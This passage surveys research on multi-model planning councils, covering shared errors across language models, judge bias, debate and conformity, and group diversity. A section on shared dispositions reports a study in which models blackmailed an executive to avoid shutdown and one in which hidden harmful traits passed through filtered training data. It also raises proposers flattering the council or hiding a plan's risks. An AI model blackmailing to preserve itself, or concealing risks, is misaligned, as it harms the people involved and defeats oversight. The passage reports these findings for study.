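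Combining weak models can still produce better results than the best of them alone. Ferreira and colleagues selected 19 cases in which a mixed team of small models had beaten its best member by at least 10 points after debate. In those cases, a simple vote over nine answers from the same models beat the best member by 16 points on average. The comparison favors mixing because the best member had only one try and the researchers chose cases with large gains.

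*When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that the dispute over Mixture-of-Agents depends on how well the system selects from the drafts, which neither side had varied. A mixed team should beat copies of the best model when selection quality is above some threshold, and lose to them when it is below.

### When a weaker proposer earns its place

Suppose that 60 of every 100 planning tasks are mainly about construction and 40 mainly about ecology. The council has a good model, A, and can add only one more plan per task. It can run A again or use B, C or D. Tries are independent within each group of tasks, and the figures are invented.

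| Second proposer | Its success on construction | Its success on ecology | Its overall success | Coverage together with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 90% | 20% | 62% | 73.8% |
| C, almost as good and similar | 88% | 18% | 60% | 73.0% |
| B, weaker but good at ecology | 50% | 50% | 50% | 81.0% |
| D, weak at both | 20% | 20% | 20% | 69.6% |

B adds the most coverage, although it is 12 points less accurate than A. It solves half of the tasks that A fails, compared with 31% for a second run of A. The council would miss this extra coverage if it took the two highest scorers, A and C. D also fails on different tasks from A, but it is no better than A at ecology and much worse at construction, so a second try with D would be wasted.

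Whether the council benefits from B also depends on its evaluator. Suppose that when exactly one of the two plans is good, the evaluator picks it with probability *e*. Running A twice gives two good plans on 50.2% of tasks and exactly one on 23.6%, so the council picks a good plan with probability 0.502 + 0.236*e*. With A and B, the probability is 0.31 + 0.5*e*. B is a better choice than a second run of A only if *e* is above about 73%. If the evaluator picks at random, using B instead lowers the council's success rate from 62% to 56%.

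To choose a complementary set, the council can test the candidates on past tasks whose good solutions are known:

1. Run every candidate several times on each task.
2. Start with the model that succeeds most often.
3. Add the candidate that raises coverage most, counting another run of a model already in the set as a candidate.
4. Stop when the extra coverage isn't worth the cost, and check the set on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

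A set of models chosen for voting needs a different score, because extra wrong votes can outweigh a right one. Turkmen and colleagues prove that taking the most accurate models is best if their errors are unrelated. When errors are related, they add one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers give the most new information about the right answer. On medical exam questions, this method selected GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its error rate with five models was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

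The gain is small, but the method also avoided the common mistake of adding inaccurate models because their answers differ. A rule that rewarded accuracy and penalised similar answers added two models that were only 66% to 67% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. Marjanović and colleagues likewise found that teams chosen only for diversity had the lowest coverage of those compared, while teams chosen for accuracy, with or without diversity, had some of the highest.

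Even a well-chosen set of models may lose its variety if the models talk to each other at length. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations between models from different families ended up no more varied than conversations within one family. The council should therefore collect the plans before the proposers see each other's work.

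## Errors that different models share

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes even when they answer independently. Researchers have measured this on exam questions, legal questions, estimates, forecasts and short pieces of writing. The results are hard to compare because some studies count how often two models fail on the same question, some count how often they choose the same wrong answer, and others measure how similar two texts are.

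### The same wrong option

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models guessed at random |
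|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (open models) | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (includes models from Google, Meta and Writer) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

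Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same answer if their mistakes fell on random questions and were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* reports on an analysis of more than 130 models in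 which errors became more alike as models became more capable.

Faulty answer keys could produce some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions and every model answers those questions correctly. On the other questions, models err independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If they err on 30% of these other questions, two models that are both marked wrong have given the same answer 58% of the time. If they err on only 10%, the figure rises to 89%, because faulty questions now make up most of those on which both are marked wrong. CAPA also rises, from about 0.12 to 0.32, although the models share no misconceptions. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam collection behind the Helm figures, contain some error. Finding out how much of the trend is real would require checking the questions that the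 strongest models all miss.

### Panels that vote

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as a panel of judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

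The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

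Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and the majority of annotators is not always right. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.5. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

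| Method | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote scored below the best model but about ten points above the average one, so voting is still useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. The share of questions that at least one model answered correctly is less impressive than it looks, because each question had four options and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

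### Estimates and forecasts

Numerical estimates show whether models err in the same direction, which multiple-choice tests usually can't. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 rough estimation questions to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3, Phi-4 and OLMo 2, as well as gpt-oss-20b. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are equivalent to only about 1.65 independent ones.

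Each of the 15 models, on average, overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion, so averaging their estimates can't correct these shared errors. Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Frontier models and models with reasoning modes switched on may behave differently.

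Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a higher correlation for forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

The method makes a high correlation almost inevitable. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the forecast, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters with no skill independently give probabilities scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77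 is therefore weak evidence that the models reason alike. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

### Judges that favour similar models

When one model judges another without an answer key, it marks the mistakes they share as correct. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each of several developers as a judge and counted another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, and often overrated those from its own developer the most. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had gotten wrong itself.

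Goel and colleagues tested whether using a judge from another developer solves the problem. Nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. The researchers had already measured each judge's similarity to each model on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

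All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Excluding a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to prevent this bias. In the flood case, a judge that rules out seawater getting behind a wall through the storm drains will approve a wall without drain valves, whichever developer's model proposed it.

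### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that models also give similar responses to requests with no right answer. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Across a wider set of requests, they used an embedding model to measure how similar the responses were and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

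Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which typically have a similarity score of about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request would look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. Neither study has a reliable human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might do it as often as the models do.

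They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled 80.5% of the responses as containing a river. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were more common than a weaver (13.6%). There were also many rarer images, but most of them appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors.

If flood plans follow the same pattern and each proposer recommends a sea wall 80% of the time, five independent proposers will all recommend one about a third of the time. Asking each proposer for several options might be a better way to find rare ones. In the metaphor test, the most effective rewordings of the request reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, but they did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

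### Why developers' families matter in some studies

Some studies find that models from one family make especially similar errors, and others find almost no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define a family. The largest difference in the table comes from *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images.

| Study | Relatives in the test | Error correlation within families | Across families |
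|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud | Fine-tuned versions of one model, one model with two prompts, and separate releases | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Kohli | One pair from OpenAI and one from Meta | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Open-weight models of different sizes and releases | 0.833 | 0.825 |

Bugaud's families include near copies, so their errors should be similar. The HuggingFace leaderboard also contains many models built on the same base. On that leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 points, and a shared company raised it by 6.6. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, too few to show whether models from the same family make more similar errors. The three most similar pairs on that panel came from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60).

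Manrique and colleagues report that models group by capability and not by developer. But their measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so strong models would group together even if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions.

The studies suggest that recent common ancestry matters more than a shared developer in whether models make the same errors. Two fine-tuned versions of one model are close to a single proposer, but separate releases from one company may differ as much as models from rival companies, as Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 did in the tests by Marjanović and colleagues.

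Voting systems can correct for models that are near copies by having each family of related models vote internally and then counting one vote per family. This helped when five related models had outvoted a correct one. On the main image benchmark, the best model was right but outvoted on 2.5% of questions, and family voting raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 26%. Across all questions on three benchmarks, a tuned version changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.5 points, because it also gave more weight to weak families.

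### Possible causes

Several features of how developers build models could make their errors alike:

- **Common web text.** If thousands of pages repeat a false claim, every model that trains on them may learn it.
- **Training on other models' outputs.** A model that learns from another's answers can copy its mistakes along with its skills.
- **Similar post-training.** Raters at different companies may reward the same confident tone or the same conventional answer.
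- **The same benchmarks.** Developers who improve their models against the same tests may leave the same untested skills weak.

Hard questions alone can also make models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. But difficulty doesn't explain why models choose the same wrong option. When two models are both wrong on HELM, they agree 60% of the time, while guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. An especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key could still explain this agreement.

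Researchers have tried to separate these explanations. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 estimation questions, out of 529, on which the models agreed with each other but were far from the answer key. Removing them reduced the models' shared error by only about 5%. Kohli grouped questions by how much the human annotators disagreed, and this measure of difficulty explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. With finer groups, it explained up to a third, depending on the dataset. A question can be easy for people and hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the gap than these figures indicate.

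Shared errors can have several causes, as the Colombian test shows. Of its ten hardest questions, two asked about a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. Two others had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which the models tended to avoid. Supplying the missing document would probably help every model, but it would not correct a shared habit of avoiding "none".

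There is much less evidence about which part of training is responsible for shared errors. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters had misjudged the same kinds of topic as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with the models having learned those biases from human writing, but the correlation rests on only five categories. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. That suggests a common source, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of one. A proper test would be to train several models that differ only in their data or only in their post-training, then compare their mistakes on questions with carefully checked answers.

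### Shared dispositions

Proposers could also share undesirable tendencies, such as flattering the council or hiding a plan's risks. *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behaviour in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But they show that replacing one developer's model with another's may not remove a bad tendency.

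Training data can also pass on a tendency that nobody can see in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the first model had learned harmful behaviour instead, the copy gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had filtered the numbers.

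The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. According to the researchers, when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs also pulls its weights towards the other's, including the parts that produce the trait. Using separately trained models should therefore protect a council from traits passed on in this hidden way. It doesn't help when the training text shows the behaviour openly, since any model can learn to flatter from flattering answers.

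### What the measurements imply for plans

Most of these studies use questions with one right answer and a few wrong ones. A flood plan can succeed or fail in many ways, so a 60% chance that two models choose the same wrong option doesn't mean that 60% of failed plans will fail alike. The same mistake may also affect two plans very differently. An error of half a metre in the tide height could ruin a plan to build a sea wall but make little difference to a plan to buy out the lowest streets.

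The résumé test by Kim and colleagues is somewhat closer to judging plans. Twenty models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. As with the forecasts, subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings raises this figure.

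They then simulated up to 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so part of this agreement between models is desirable. If the council asked several models to shortlist flood plans, they might all leave out a plan that was unusual but sound.

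The measurements apply more safely to parts of a plan than to the whole. Estimating tide heights and construction costs is like answering the estimation questions, where mixing models helped only a little. Choosing between a wall and a wetland is more like answering the open-ended requests, where one idea may dominate but alternatives exist. Neither kind of test measures how often two complete plans would fail together.

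### Estimating shared errors from past tasks

An operator can measure shared errors by testing the models on past tasks with known results. The tasks should resemble the new ones, and the models should not have seen the results in training. Kohli's estimate of the effective number became stable at about 200 questions. Few councils have 200 finished flood projects, so most may have to test the models on smaller pieces of the work, such as estimating costs or finding the flaw in an old design.

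Suppose the operator runs proposers A and B on 200 such tasks and marks each result as a success or failure, using criteria fixed in advance. The counts are invented.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 110 | 30 |
| A fails | 20 | 40 |

The error correlation is the product of the two matching cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

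(110 × 40 − 30 × 20) / √(140 × 60 × 130 × 70) ≈ 0.43.

If the failures were unrelated, A and B would both fail on about 21 tasks instead of 40. With only 200 tasks, the true correlation could easily be 0.1 higher or lower. The operator can estimate this uncertainty by drawing 200 tasks at random from the list with replacement, recalculating the correlation, and repeating the process many times.

The operator should also run A twice. If both runs fail on 54 tasks, two runs of A produce at least one good plan 73% of the time, compared with 80% for A and B together, so B is the better choice for the second attempt.

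To see how much of the correlation comes from difficulty, the operator can group tasks of similar difficulty and shuffle each proposer's results within each group. This keeps each proposer's failure rate in each group but breaks any other link between the proposers. When Kohli did this, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so the difficulty groups explained only a small part of the original correlation.

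Finally, someone should read the 40 tasks on which both proposers failed. If most of them involved an outdated record, the council can correct the record and keep both models. If both models repeatedly left out maintenance costs, the council can add those costs to the prompt or give that part of the work to an engineer. If the marking was wrong, the operator should correct it and recalculate the correlation before replacing either proposer. The test also needs repeating whenever a developer updates one of the models, because the new version may make different mistakes.

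## What happens when proposers see each other's work

Those error correlations describe proposers that work separately. Proposers that read each other's plans can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also copy them.

### One round of discussion

Group discussion among language models, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, works like this. (Debate before a judge is a different arrangement, which a later section covers.)

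1. Each proposer answers the question privately.
2. Software shows each proposer the others' answers, often with their reasoning.
3. Each proposer writes a revised answer.
4. After one or more rounds of this, the software takes a majority vote.

A proposer that changes its answer after a discussion has not necessarily conformed to the majority. Suppose three of five proposers propose the harbour for the town's pumping station and two propose the school. After the discussion, one of the two switches to the harbour. It may have followed the majority, or the others' arguments may have persuaded it. It may also have been so undecided that it would have switched if simply asked again.

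*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of these happens. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from a hard exam collection. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In one it reconsidered on its own, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

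Five copies each answered 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 cases. In 37% of these, the copy changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. In the other 3,277, it kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, but in 29.3% of them it switched to a peer's answer after seeing what its peers had chosen. Counting every change after exposure as conformity would have put the conformity rate at 47%.

Even the 29.3% probably includes some chance switches, because each copy reconsidered alone only once and GPT-4o is inconsistent. On another exam, it gave different answers in 22% of pairs of identical requests. Since all five copies run the same model, a chance switch will often produce an answer that a peer has also given.

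The changes went in both directions.

| When the copy changed its answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers, to one of those answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reading peers' reasoning, to one of their answers | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The next table shows how this affected accuracy. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost.

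| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Reading the peers' reasoning made individual answers more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when the copies reconsidered alone, and reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. Many individual gains also don't affect the vote, because a fourth or fifth right answer makes no difference once three copies are right.

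Models vary a lot in how often they change their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% alone but only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made it less likely to change its own.

### The pull of the majority

Whether a copy kept its answer depended heavily on how many of its four peers gave the same answer. This table covers copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. The last two columns include only copies with a wrong answer that had at least one peer with the right answer.

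| Peers who shared the copy's answer | Right copy adopts a wrong answer, seeing answers only | The same, with reasoning | Wrong copy adopts the right answer, seeing answers only | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| 1 | 42% | 61% | 48% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 19% | 15% |

When only one copy was right, it nearly always gave up its answer after reading the others' reasoning. This is bad for coverage, because when only one proposer has a good plan, the set will include a good plan only if that proposer keeps it.

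The same pull toward the majority corrects mistakes when the majority is right. When Hao and colleagues chose the peers' answers themselves, copies that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one 6% of the time if no peers were right, 14% if one was, 61% if two were and 89% if three were. But in ordinary discussions, about half of the copies that held firmly to a wrong answer had no peer with the right one, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

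Models are more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when it comes with a plausible argument. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 87% of the time when the peer added a convincing but false argument. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, so the increases are more informative than the rates themselves.

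Herding can happen even if every proposer reasons sensibly. Suppose proposers choose between two plans one after another, and each has private evidence that favours the better plan 70% of the time. If the first two choose the same plan, the third should follow them even if its own evidence disagrees, because it is outnumbered two to one. Every later proposer is in the same position, so their choices add no information. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the worse plan with probability

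0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%,

no matter how many proposers follow. Nine proposers voting privately would choose the worse plan only about 10% of the time, and adding more would lower that further. Economists call this kind of herding an information cascade.

### Agreement without persuasion

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models that had given in to a majority. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid". After the model answered, three scripted peers all said "Rome", and the model answered again.

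The researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing. They measured how often "Spain" was among the top 100 words in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. The last two columns show that difference for models that had switched to their peers' answer.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Original middle step still present | The same, with the model's first answer hidden |
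|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 25 points |

A model can output "Rome" while still representing "Spain" internally. This doesn't prove that it internally favors "Madrid", since it could derive "Spain" again from the question alone. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "Spain" signal, only the two Qwen models returned to their original answers. Still, a unanimous final round is weak evidence that the discussion persuaded any of the models.

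Hiding Qwen3.5-4B's first answer from the model raised the rate at which it gave in from 8% to 89%. If the council lets proposers confer, it should therefore keep showing each proposer its own draft.

### Why studies of debate disagree

Yilun Du, Shuang Li and colleagues proposed this form of debate in 2023 and reported that it improved models' arithmetic and strategic reasoning. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li found that a majority vote on the first answers explained much of the gain that others had credited to debate.

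Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the votes of ten three-agent teams before and after two rounds of debate. The teams were different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Debate improved six teams on school mathematics, three on a general exam and none on common-sense questions. On the general exam, a team with one of each model gained 5.6 points, while a team of one Llama and two Mistrals lost 12. Some of the gains may have come from answering again, because these figures include no comparison with agents that reconsidered alone.

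*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with reconsidering alone. It tested three small models on two hard benchmarks, running teams of ten copies of the same model for three rounds. Debate scored lower for every model on both benchmarks, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, mostly because every copy read the other nine copies' reasoning. These are the results for arithmetic problems with awkwardly large numbers, where lucky guesses are unlikely.

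| Model | Vote after reconsidering alone | Vote after debate | At least one copy right, first answers | After reconsidering alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 58.8% | 39.7% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.3% | 45.3% | 54.7% | 48.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 57.0% | 67.0% | 53.0% |

The last three columns measure coverage, which matters more to a council that can check plans. Every model had lower coverage after debate than after reconsidering alone. Debate may have harmed Ministral less than its figures indicate, because the researchers traced much of its trouble to a length limit that cut off its replies.

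Debate also made the copies agree more without making them more accurate. On the other benchmark, a set of hard exam questions, an average of 90% of Qwen's copies agreed after debate, compared with 82% after reconsidering alone. But the vote was right less often after debate (60.7% against 66.7%). A council that took agreement as a sign of quality would have trusted the worse answers more.

The studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different things. Debate often beats a single answer and sometimes beats a vote on first answers, but neither Hao and colleagues nor Bertalanič and Fortuna found that it produced better votes than having each proposer reconsider its answer alone.

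The result also depends on how accurate the agents already are. Let *a* be the share of agents that are right, *v* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong during a round, and *r* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right. After the round, the share that is right is

*a*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is an improvement only if *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *v*). For Qwen, *r* was 18.8% and *v* was 6.9% on the arithmetic problems, so a round of debate would raise individual accuracy if it was below about 73%. On the exam questions, where *v* was 12.9% and *r* about the same, the limit was about 59%. Strong teams therefore have more to lose, unless their members are also better at resisting bad arguments.

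Agents may also benefit more from debate when they can check each other's reasoning. This would explain why Wynn and colleagues' teams gained most often in mathematics, but not why Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams did worse in arithmetic than agents reconsidering alone. The accuracy results all come from small or older models. Stronger models might reject more bad arguments, although in a preliminary test a larger version of Qwen followed the majority even more often.

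### When groups write proposals together

Flood plans rarely have one right answer to vote on. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied a task closer to planning. Groups of usually three agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, discussed a machine learning topic and then wrote one research proposal. For each type of group, the researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics and measured how much the proposals differed.

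Their main measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many completely different proposals would be as varied as the actual set. It uses the same calculation as *K*\*, Yang and colleagues' estimate of effective channels. If half the proposals are copies of one idea and half are copies of an unrelated idea, the score is 2. When five doctoral students judged which sets of proposals were more varied, the majority agreed with the score 87% of the time.

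DeepSeek-V3 also rated 60 proposals from each type of group for quality, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Personas in the group | Vendi Score, all topics pooled | Overall quality | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students with no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
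| Researchers with no distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The junior groups produced the most varied proposals, and the interdisciplinary experts produced the least varied. The experts' proposals scored 0.6 points higher for overall quality but seemed harder to carry out.

The difference in variety is much smaller within a single topic, which is the relevant comparison for someone who wants plans for one problem. There, the junior groups averaged 2.76 and the experts 2.20. Elsewhere the paper gives the experts' score as 3.09, which would put them ahead of the junior groups. In a separate test with no leaders, senior personas produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces variety only when combined with hierarchy.

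The transcripts show how a leader can narrow a discussion. In one neuroscience session, the leader asked one collaborator to cover brain imaging and the other its limits. Both kept to their assignments, and the final proposal's title recombined the leader's opening themes. Collaborators began by agreeing or building on what others had said in about 61% of the leader-led sessions, and began with an objection in fewer than 1%. By contrast, in a junior group discussing causal reasoning, one agent asked how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causes, a problem nobody had raised.

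Larger groups added little variety. Going from three agents to seven raised the average variety score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32, an increase of only 7%, and took more than twice as much compute. For a council, this comparison is more relevant than the fall in score per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, which the researchers treat as lost efficiency. A session produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there was little reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the group.

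Using different models helped more, at least for some groups. The three experts' score rose from 2.20 to 2.94 when they ran on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but the 2.94 is an average over only five topics and the 2.20 over twenty. For the junior groups, mixing models made no clear difference in the five-topic test but raised the score from 2.76 to 3.40 in a test on all twenty.

All these scores compare the final proposals of separate sessions. They don't measure how many good ideas each group dropped before writing its proposal, which is the loss a council would most want to know about.

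### People brainstorming alone and together

Research on human brainstorming measures something closer to that loss. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that people come up with more ideas in groups. To test this, psychologists compare how many ideas come from a group that talks and from the same number of people working alone. They pool the ideas of the people who worked alone and count duplicates once. Brian Mullen, Craig Johnson and Eduardo Salas combined the results of many such experiments in 1991 and found that the people working alone produced more ideas in total.

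People brainstorming in a group tend to produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe identified one main cause in 1987, which is that only one person can speak at a time and people find it hard to think of ideas while they listen. Group members may also make less effort, defer to someone of higher status, or suppress doubts to preserve unity, as in the groupthink that Irving Janis described in government committees.

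Not all of these causes apply to language models. A model doesn't lose its train of thought while another one writes, because models can run at the same time. But once a model sees a peer's work, that work is part of its input and affects what it writes next. Just seeing others' answers can influence people too. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that showing people each other's estimates made the estimates more alike without making the group more accurate.

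### Rules for keeping proposers apart

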